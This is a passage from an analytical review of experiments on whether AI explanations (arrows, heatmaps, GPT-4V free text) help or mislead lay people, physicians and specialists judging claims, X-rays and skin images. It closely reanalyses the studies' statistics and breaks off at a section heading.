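In the experiment, the AI wrongly judged the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" to be true, with 73% certainty. Its free-text explanation quoted a statement that the vast majority of brands have mesh bags made of 20–30% plastic. In the excerpt, that statement comes right after the sentence "Yes, but not all tea bags." Highlighting the quoted statement would have marked real, relevant evidence and still misled the reader. Anyone who opened the box containing the excerpts could see that the claim was false and that both excerpts came from companies advertising their own plastic-free tea bags, which is a reason to treat the health warnings with some caution.

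Another claim was that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland. The AI classified it as false with 78% certainty. Its explanation described the valley as scenic and good for walking, and suggested that it therefore had plenty of green space. But one of the excerpts stated that it was fair to call the valley one of the least wooded areas. Some participants described catching mistakes by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

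Lay readers can still misjudge a source they have read. Participants complained that they could not tell where the excerpts came from, and some looked for other signs of quality. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence contained "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen did not show whether a source was respectable. The task was easier than real fact-checking because participants did not have to find the relevant passages in long documents.

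An experiment without AI provides better evidence that outside sources improve lay people's judgement, because the researchers assigned access to those sources at random. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how misleading several hundred news articles were. Some only read the article. Others also had to search the web for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third group reviewed up to four of those links. Liberals and conservatives disagreed less after searching or reviewing links than after only reading the article. Searching brought the ratings closest to those of professional journalists. The average rating of 16 or more searchers predicted a journalist's rating better than the average of three other journalists did.

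That result is for groups, and averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, so a single lay reader with a search engine would probably do worse. The searchers may also have been more diligent to begin with, since 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read.

Resnick and colleagues also describe earlier research that may help explain why highlights do little for lay readers of news. Journalists assessing an article tended to look up what other sources said about its claims and author. College students, and even history professors, concentrated on signals within the article and judged it less well as a result. Highlights keep lay readers' attention on the article, whereas readers who open a source are doing part of what a journalist would do.

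## Radiologists and other physicians reading annotated X-rays

Highlights may help less specialised readers most when used on medical images, although they seem to do little for lay readers of news. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave correct diagnostic advice to 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Arrows pointing to the abnormality on the X-ray raised the radiologists' accuracy by 3.41 percentage points and the other physicians' by 5.66, but only the other physicians' gain was statistically significant.

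### Correct advice with and without arrows

The participants practised in the United States and Canada. Each reviewed eight cases online. Every case included a short patient history, a chest X-ray they could enlarge and adjust, and advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. A senior radiologist had written the advice and drawn arrows on the X-rays. Each participant saw the arrows on four cases, chosen at random. About half read that the advice came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

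Physicians could accept the diagnosis, accept it with a slight change, or reject it and give their own. Since the diagnosis was always right, Gaube and colleagues counted both kinds of acceptance as accurate. They excluded two cases from the analysis because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault had removed the arrows from the other.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
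|---|---|---|
| Effect of arrows (percentage points) | +3.41 (p = 0.120) | +5.66 (p = 0.042) |
| Effect of the AI label (percentage points) | +3.15 (p = 0.155) | +4.22 (p = 0.129) |
| Accuracy with arrows and AI label | 94.6% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy with no arrows and human label | 88.0% | about 77% |

The figure of 77% comes from subtracting the two effects from 86.8%. The same subtraction reproduces the published 88% for radiologists.

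The expert–lay interaction is 3.41 − 5.66, or about −2 points, so the arrows helped the radiologists slightly less than the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues did not test this difference, the same omission as in the experiment with journalists and crowdworkers. A rough calculation from the published p-values puts the margin of error at about 7 points either way, so the arrows might have helped the radiologists more.

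### Why the radiologists had little to gain

Without arrows and with the human label, the radiologists were right 88% of the time, so no explanation could have added more than 12 points. The other physicians had about 23 points to gain. They gained more points than the radiologists did, but the radiologists' errors fell by a larger proportion. Between the last two rows of the table, which compare the combined effect of the arrows and the AI label, the radiologists' errors fell by more than half, from 12% to 5.4%, and the other physicians' errors fell by about 43%. On the one X-ray that both groups found much harder than the rest, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

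Another reason, Gaube and colleagues suggest, is that radiologists could already tell from the written findings where to look, while other physicians may have found an arrow easier to follow than the wording.

Highlighting the regions of an X-ray that influenced an AI can help radiologists when they have room to improve on the task. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw these regions highlighted than when they saw only the AI's answer.

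### The "non-experts" were doctors

The physicians whom Gaube and colleagues call non-experts often read chest X-rays at work, sometimes at night or at weekends when no radiologist is available. They had practised for 10.8 years on average, slightly longer than the radiologists, but lacked specialist training in reading images. When an arrow points to a faint line near the edge of a lung, an emergency physician who overlooked the line can still judge whether it looks like a collapsed lung, while someone with no medical training has to take the diagnosis on trust.

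The experiment therefore compares two kinds of domain expert, and its result doesn't carry over to lay users. Reviews of AI explanations in medicine help little here, because they may deliberately exclude lay participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 studies because the participants had no knowledge relevant to the task.

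AI explanations can help lay people assess written medical material. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 crowdworkers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. However, the crowdworkers did not have to interpret the images themselves, because a radiologist had already described each one in writing.

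In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used explanations of single lesions to catch mistakes about those lesions, but the explanations did not let them check how the AI had combined the lesions into a cancer stage.

The arrows were also clearer than many real explanations, because a radiologist had drawn them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses from 1 to 5. For understandability, a box around the abnormality averaged 3.67, compared with 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation. Heatmaps, which colour the regions that influenced a model, averaged 2.73.

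### When agreement counts as accuracy

The main limit of the 2023 experiment is that all the advice was correct. A physician who followed the arrow, examined the region and confirmed the diagnosis got the same score as one who saw an official-looking arrow and clicked "agree", so the scores don't show whether physicians checked the advice or just accepted it.

The results for the label suggest that physicians were to some extent simply following the advice. An AI label gives them nothing to check on the X-ray, yet it raised measured accuracy by 3.15 points among radiologists and 4.22 among the other physicians, nearly as much as the arrows did. Neither gain was significant on its own, but in the model that pooled both groups, the label made a significant difference when the advice came without arrows. If a label can make people readier to agree, an arrow might do the same. The arrows also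 left physicians' confidence almost unchanged, which would be surprising if physicians had used them to confirm the diagnosis themselves.

Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because, with only eight cases, one or two obvious mistakes might have led physicians to stop trusting the adviser. They could therefore estimate only *G*, the gain from an explanation when the AI is right, and not *L*, the loss when it is wrong. Suppose a real AI is right 75% of the time and the arrows still add 5.66 points for non-radiologists in those cases. The arrows would then do net harm if they subtracted more than 17 points when the AI is wrong (0.75 × 5.66 ÷ 0.25). At 90% accuracy, the loss would have to exceed 51 points. More persuasive explanations are therefore less risky when the AI is more accurate, but the experiment does not show how large the loss would be.

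### The same cases with wrong advice

Two years earlier, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had used the same eight cases with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, all without arrows. The wrong diagnoses came with plausible written findings to support them.

Radiologists were 40 points less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians were 38 points less accurate. Despite these similar drops, the groups differed greatly in how well they could tell good advice from bad. The last two rows of this table are derived from the published results.

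| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Average share of wrong diagnoses accepted | 50% | 62% |
| Average share of correct diagnoses accepted | 90% | 75% |

Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about 41 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the difference for the other physicians was only 13 percentage points. Radiologists also rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

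These figures may overstate overreliance, because nobody diagnosed the cases without advice first. The scoring was generous, since it counted rejecting a wrong diagnosis as correct even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one.

In 2023, Gaube and colleagues argued that their new participants would also have accepted wrong advice, because physicians in the two experiments had accepted correct advice without arrows at similar rates. This is plausible, but the 2021 experiment had no arrows and the 2023 experiment had no wrong advice, so they don't show whether arrows make physicians more or less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. An arrow might expose the mistake by pointing at healthy tissue, or it might make the diagnosis look better supported.

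An experiment on brain scans suggests that an AI's mistaken marks mislead less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the walls of blood vessels. In some scans, the AI had marked harmless structures by mistake. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with its marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The marks were also both the AI's answer and its explanation, so the experiment can't show how readers would have responded to the answer without marks.

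Experience gives less protection against wrong AI suggestions in some tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. When the AI suggested a wrong category, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

### Separating the explanation from the answer

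Less experienced doctors often gain more from AI, even in studies that don't vary the explanation. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), AI help raised the share of cancers detected by 4.7 percentage points for junior trainees in Singapore and 8.7 points for senior trainees. Consultants gained 2 points, which could be due to chance. Studies that separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counted 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

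*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making the comparison that the X-ray studies lack. It gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI scans and randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, including its mistakes: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

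Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with little explanation. These rates give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' view that accuracy improved because radiologists can better judge the AI's answer when they can follow its reasoning.

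Part of the gain may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical correction for this difference. It was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, though that left fewer cases.

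The pattern was broadly the same for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, and for generalists and specialists. On cases in their own specialty, specialists gained 13 points from step-by-step reasoning and 8 from a diagnosis with little explanation, so the reasoning added about 5 points. This is close to the 7 points it added for all radiologists, so the results don't suggest that explanations help only the less specialised. But the comparison is rough, because generalists judged all 20 cases and specialists only those in their field.

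Other experiments suggest that less experienced readers can benefit less. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed limb X-rays to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take the images. Participants saw a heatmap first and then the AI's diagnosis, which was right for 12 of the 21 examinations. The AI's feedback improved accuracy in both groups when the AI was right. However, it did not help the students on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes an experiment with 16 professionals, including spine surgeons and radiologists, in which a system called Judicial AI helped experienced users most. Less experienced users found it more mentally demanding.

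### Lung cancer specialists and other oncologists

A doctor can check an arrow against the X-ray, but can't confirm from a patient's file how a tumour will respond to a drug. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations for predictions of drug response. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other cancer doctors, some of them still in training, judged whether patients' advanced lung tumours would shrink or stay stable with immunotherapy. One specialist and one non-specialist assessed each of the 100 patients.

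The doctors first used the patient's clinical data and any available images. They then saw the same material with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation, which shows how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. For example, the cancer's spread to the brain might lower the predicted chance of a response.

Sensitivity, the share of responding patients whom the doctors correctly identified, rose from 68% to 83% among specialists and from 77% to 90% among non-specialists. Both increases were significant and similar in size. Overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%.

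Specificity, the share of non-responding patients whom the doctors correctly identified, fell slightly; the published totals imply a drop from just under 30% to about 24%. The doctors were already too optimistic about most patients whose cancer would progress, and the tool did not correct this. Since 65 of the 100 patients responded, a doctor who predicted a response for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. Much of the gain in sensitivity may reflect doctors predicting a response more often. That could still be useful if missing a patient who would respond is the worse mistake, but the gain is weak evidence that doctors became better at telling responders from non-responders.

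Specialists followed wrong suggestions more often than non-specialists (72.2% against 63.6%). This conflicts with the 2021 X-ray results, but with at most 100 judgments per group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Which group gained more also depends on the measure. Non-specialists improved more at estimating how long patients would live, with their total score rising by 6.5%, compared with 2.5% for specialists.

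Prelaj and colleagues did not test predictions without explanations, so they cannot show that SHAP contributed anything. The doctors also judged each patient without the tool first, and a second look alone may have helped. Agreement between specialists and non-specialists rose from 0.11 to 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It could have risen because the doctors learned something from the explanations or because they copied the same prediction.

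## Lay people and primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions

The experiments with X-rays and scans compared doctors with other doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both people without medical training and primary care physicians, and gave both groups some wrong AI advice. They concluded that free-text explanations led lay people to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while physicians kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong. The first conclusion is fairly well supported, but the evidence for the second is much weaker, because without the AI the physicians were right only about one time in nine and so had very little accuracy to lose.

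### Two tasks and four kinds of help

Xu and colleagues recruited 623 lay people through Prolific and Facebook groups. Participants first read a short lesson on using the ABCDE checklist to look for asymmetry, an irregular border, mixed colours, a large diameter and changes over time. They then decided whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI's answer was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two.

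The 153 physicians had a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three diagnoses, most likely first, while the software suggested completions from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a scaly rash), Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer of the immune system that affects the skin). On average, the AI diagnosed 9.5 of the 12 correctly. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

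The software randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of help. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis and a confidence score. Others also saw either a heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a free-text explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images.

An image classifier made the diagnoses, and the researchers gave each one, right or wrong, to a separate model, GPT-4V, to explain in brief bullet points. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its explanations could be plausible but could reflect the classifier's actual reasons only by luck. For lay people, the researchers also told GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE checklist, which the participants had just learned, and to list only criteria it was certain of. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have made the explanations sound more confident.

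About half of the participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's help and could change their answer. The others saw the help from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. The before-and-after results come from the first group, because only they answered before seeing the help.

The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, repeats the preprint's main figures for lay people with free text: a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong. The more detailed results come from the preprint.

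### Lay people followed free text in both directions

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. Every kind of help raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and free text had the largest effect in both cases. The last column of this table, calculated from the AI-right and AI-wrong columns, shows how accurate the AI must be for people to do better with it than without it.

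| Help | Change, AI-right (points) | Change, AI-wrong (points) | Change over all cases (points) | AI accuracy needed to beat no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Free text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

Free text did best overall because the AI was right on ten of the twelve photographs. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on those ten and fell by 21.1 points on the other two, for a net gain of (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.7 points. The average participant gained 1.3 correct answers on the photographs the AI got right and lost 0.4 on those it got wrong.

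After Xu and colleagues corrected for age, experience of skin disease and other differences between participants, free text raised accuracy by 5.1 points more than prediction alone when the AI was right (p = 0.183) and lowered it by 6.2 points more when the AI was wrong (p = 0.108). Neither difference is significant by itself, but the gap between them is (p = 0.032), which means that free text made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right. This is good evidence that the text persuaded people, but weaker evidence about how much good or harm it did in either case.

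The preprint gives an example of a harmful explanation. The classifier mistook an unusual-looking mole for a melanoma, and the explanation, "the shape of one half does not match the other half", supported the mistake. Irregular moles are often asymmetrical, so a lay reader could see the asymmetry in the photograph and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. To reject it, they would need to know that harmless moles can look like this too.

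Free text seems to have persuaded lay people even when dermatologists saw little value in it. Three dermatologists rated the heatmaps, similar images and texts for correctness and for how much they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated low, free text raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps and 9 points more than similar images. (The preprint gives different p-values for these comparisons in its text and tables, but all are below 0.05.) When the AI was right and its explanation was rated high, the three forms did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, free text also made lay people's confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

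Almost all of the overall improvement came from the harmless moles. With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, an increase that could easily be chance. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but did not measurably help people find more melanomas.

### When free text would do worse than prediction alone

The ten-to-two ratio was the researchers' choice, and a less accurate AI would make free text look worse. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Compared with prediction alone, free text gains 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and loses 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. The two kinds of help are equally good when the gain and the loss cancel out:

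*a* × 4.8 = (1 − *a*) × 6.5

*a* = 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) = 0.58

If these effects stay the same at other levels of AI accuracy, and only average accuracy matters, free text is better than prediction alone whenever the AI is worth using. Free text is worse only when the AI is right less than about 58% of the time, and people already do better without the AI when it is right less than 61% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of help (last column of the table). With an AI that is right half the time, free text would lower lay people's accuracy by 3.9 points, and prediction alone would lower it by 3.0.

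Classifiers that tell melanomas from moles can do better than 58%. The one in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) was 86.5% accurate on images from the same sources as its training data and 76.9% accurate on images from a clinic outside those sources. Accuracy may be lower still on people's own phone pictures.

Average accuracy is a poor guide when some mistakes do more harm than others. With the AI right in 10 of 12 cases, as in Xu and colleagues' study, free text adds 4.8 × 10 ÷ 12 = 4.0 points from the cases the AI got right and loses 6.5 × 2 ÷ 12 = 1.1 points from those it got wrong. Free text would lose its advantage over prediction alone if a mistake on a case the AI got wrong were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as a mistake on a case it got right. That is quite possible when the AI calls a melanoma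 a mole, since the person may put off seeing a doctor. When it calls a mole a melanoma, the only harm may be an unnecessary appointment. The preprint doesn't report how free text affected these two mistakes separately.

The 58% is also a rough figure. The corrected effects of 5.1 and 6.2 points, which both have wide margins of error, would put it at 55%.

### Physicians gained most from prediction alone

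Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

| Help | Gain, first diagnosis (points) | Gain, any of three diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heatmap | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Free text | 17.7 | 36.9 |

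Zewe's MIT news article about the research, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. That is true of the averages for the first diagnosis, but the 8.1-point lead over free text was not significant (p = 0.205 in the preprint's table and 0.268 in its text), and the margin of error runs from a lead of about 21 points to a deficit of 4. When any of the three diagnoses could count, heatmaps came first. Free text came last on both measures, which is a reason to doubt that it helped physicians, but the data don't show that it worsened their performance.

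The size of the gains also depends partly on the choice of photographs. The classifier that diagnosed the four main conditions had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for each condition) of only 47.8%, but the researchers picked photographs so that physicians would see it succeed about 79% of the time. If physicians gained nothing from wrong answers and as much as before from right ones, the classifier's real accuracy would have raised the accuracy of their first diagnoses by about 13 percentage points instead of 21.5. Lay people saw their classifier succeed 83% of the time, close to its balanced accuracy of 85%.

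### Did expertise protect the physicians?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of help they got. Xu and colleagues call this resilience and attribute it to medical training. In Zewe's article, the lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is sensible, but the lay people who lost 21.1 points with free text had also given a diagnosis before they saw the AI, so having an answer in mind was evidently not enough to protect them.

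The steady accuracy is also much weaker evidence of resilience than it appears. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, even if they copy every wrong answer, which researchers call a floor effect. The sample is also small. An even split of the 153 physicians would put about 19 in each combination of help and order. With two or three cases each where the AI was wrong, those 19 would have given 40 to 50 answers, of which about five would have been right at the start. Five answers are too few to show whether free text is more misleading than a heatmap.

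Accuracy also misses most of the cases in which a physician might follow bad advice. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician types "eczema" and the AI suggests psoriasis. If the physician switches to psoriasis, she has followed a wrong suggestion, but her score stays at zero. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would reveal this. For cases where the AI was wrong, the preprint instead reports changes in accuracy, along with examples of photographs on which physicians followed the AI to a wrong answer.

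The answer format also protected physicians from the AI's errors, because they could list their own diagnosis first and the AI's second. Many probably did so, since the AI raised the success rate for all three diagnoses twice as much as for the first alone. Lay people had to choose between melanoma and mole, so when they disagreed with the AI, they could follow it only by giving up their own answer.

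Physicians seem to have been slow to accept good advice too. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. If they had always entered the AI's answer as their first diagnosis, they would have been right about 79% of the time. Someone who mostly sticks to their own opinion will resist wrong advice even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

Another experiment suggests that lay people might have looked just as resilient on an open question. Google Research's *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* describes a survey in which 2,345 people tried to identify the conditions in skin cases. According to Lutton (2026), in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, they were right 7.9% of the time with an ordinary web search, 22.8% with AI predictions and 36.2% with suggestions from a panel of dermatologists. The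 7.9% is not directly comparable with the physicians' 11.5%, because the cases were different. But lay people who start at 7.9% can lose at most 7.9 points when the AI is wrong, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that they had resisted the AI's errors.

Xu and colleagues warn that the lay and physician results are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. Comparing them anyway leaves it uncertain whether free text affects the two groups differently. The table shows the effect of free text relative to prediction alone, after the preprint's corrections. The last two columns are rough calculations from the preprint's published margins of error.

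| Cases | Lay people (points) | Physicians (points) | Physicians minus lay people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-right | +5.1 | −10.0 | −15 | ±14 |
| AI-wrong | −6.2 | +2.8 | +9 | ±14 |
| All | +2.9 | −8.1 | −11 | ±13 |

The claim that expertise protects people from misleading text depends on the AI-wrong row, where the 9-point difference is well within the margin of error. The clearest difference, only just outside the margin, is that free text helped physicians less than it helped lay people when the AI was right. Physicians may have distrusted the text, or a few bullet points may add little when the reader has 445 diagnoses to choose from.

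### Medical students and the "deferential" label

Because lay people and physicians did different tasks, the study also tested medical students, who typed diagnoses for the same kinds of photographs as the physicians but had less training. Xu and colleagues found that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They labelled a participant "deferential" if that person misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease (p = 0.005).

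The trouble is that people can earn this label without deferring to anyone. Imagine a participant who ignores the AI completely and would get a share *p* of the AI-wrong cases right. With two such cases, the chance of getting both wrong, and so of counting as deferential, is:

(1 − *p*)²

A lay person who ignores the AI would get the label 4% of the time with a *p* of 80%, and 16% of the time with a *p* of 60%. A physician who ignores it and has a *p* of 11.5% would get the label 78% of the time, or 69% with three AI-wrong cases instead of two. On a task this hard, people mostly get the label because they could not diagnose two difficult photographs.

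A small difference in skill could therefore explain the gap between students and physicians. If everyone ignored the AI, and physicians correctly diagnosed 11.5% of the cases the AI got wrong while students correctly diagnosed 7.8%, the share of "deferential" participants would be 6.7 percentage points higher among students. The preprint's comparison adjusts for several differences between the groups, including years of experience, but not for each person's accuracy without the AI.

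The same problem affects another of its findings. Deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI, compared with 72.5% for other lay people, and the gap among physicians was 19.4 points. Zewe reports the researchers' conclusion that the people who defer most are those who do worst alone. But weak participants would be more likely to be labelled deferential even if there were no such link. There may well be one, because people who know they are struggling have good reason to take advice. Counting only switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one would avoid this problem, although the physicians had very few right answers to switch from.

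Columbia DBMI writes that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", which is a stronger claim than the preprint makes. In the preprint's analysis, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential less often than those with one to three years. People with 5 to 10 years, or with more than 20, did not differ significantly from the group with one to three years.

Even a perfect comparison between medical students and physicians would not answer the main question of whether lay people are easier to mislead than physicians, because medical students are not lay people. It could show that more training helps people who already have some. Answering the main question would require giving lay people and physicians the same photographs and the same kind of question.

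### Seeing the AI first

Final accuracy was almost the same whether people made a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate and physicians who did so were 2 points less accurate, but neither difference was significant. The evidence is more mixed than Xu and colleagues suggest when they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and call their results "clear evidence" for this.

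The case for having people answer before they see the AI rests on the deferential label. The label is linked to skill, but that matters less here because the software assigned the order at random, so the two groups should have been equally skilled. The share of lay people labelled deferential was 7 to 10 percentage points higher when the AI came first, for all four kinds of help. The preprint tests each kind separately and finds no significant difference. Pooling the four estimates gives a rise of about 9 points, with a margin of error of 5 or 6, so the effect is probably real for lay people.

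That can be true even though final accuracy did not change, because only two of the 12 cases were wrong, and gains on the other ten can easily offset a modest loss on those two.

For physicians, the same pooling gives a rise of about 8 points with a margin of error of 9, so the rise could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI highlights the physicians who saw free text first as especially deferential. In the raw data, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher in this group than among physicians who saw free text second. But with about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people, and it shrinks to 12 points (p = 0.150) after the preprint's corrections. With prediction alone, the order made no difference to physicians.

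People who answered before seeing the AI's help could still see it when they made their final choice, while those who saw it first had to decide from memory. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of seeing the AI's help early with the effect of having it on the screen at the end. If anything, hiding the help should have made people less deferential, so the rise in deference among lay people is more convincing.

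Answering first is cheap and may help a little, but the lay people who lost 21.1 points with free text had all done it.

### Dermatologists deciding between melanoma and mole

Primary care physicians are medical experts but don't specialise in skin. Chanda and colleagues gave 76 dermatologists a task much like the one the lay people did, which was to tell melanomas from moles in 16 dermoscopic images (magnified close-ups of the skin). The dermatologists first judged the images with only the AI's diagnosis. Later they saw the same images with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named a visual feature that dermatologists use, such as a particular pattern of colour, and marked where it appeared. The researchers had trained the AI to recognise these features using images that dermatologists had annotated.

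Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But a doctor can get better at a task, or at using a particular AI, without remembering any single image.

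The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, using webcams for some and a dedicated device for others, and counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. When dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis, they averaged 14.2 fixations if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. When they also saw explanations, they averaged 16.7 and 22.7. This is consistent with specialists checking an AI's answer against the image before they reject it, but harder images could also cause both more looking and more disagreement, and eye movements can't show why a person looked.

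The dermatologists agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw its explanations. They disagreed with it in 109 of 753 readings when they saw only its diagnosis, and in 95 when they also saw explanations. Since the AI was right more often than they were, agreeing with it more would have raised their accuracy even if they learned nothing about the images from the explanations.

More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations but benefited no more or less from the explanations than their junior colleagues. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and the dermatologists who used dermoscopy most benefited most. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the results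 differ because the earlier experiment measured experience by how much people used dermoscopy and the later one by years in the job. How often dermatologists practise a task may affect their benefit from explanations more than how long they have been in the job.

Dermatologists scored 2.8 points higher with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone, and free text added 2.9 points for Xu and colleagues' lay people. The match is partly a coincidence, because the images, explanations and designs differed. Still, it suggests that the overall benefit of an explanation may be much the same for specialists and lay people on this question. If expertise offers any protection, it would have to appear in the cases where the AI is wrong, but Chanda and colleagues' main results do not include the dermatologists' accuracy on those cases separately.

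## Whether experts and lay people can tell a faithful explanation from a familiar one

Participants in the skin experiment had no way to tell whether a free-text explanation was faithful. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond when given that information. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors highlights that varied separately in faithfulness and plausibility, and asked how much they trusted the model. They concluded that lay people base their trust on faithfulness and experts on plausibility. The evidence that plausibility sways experts is strong, although the experts did not ignore faithfulness. The evidence about lay people is limited.

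### Creating experts with a short lesson

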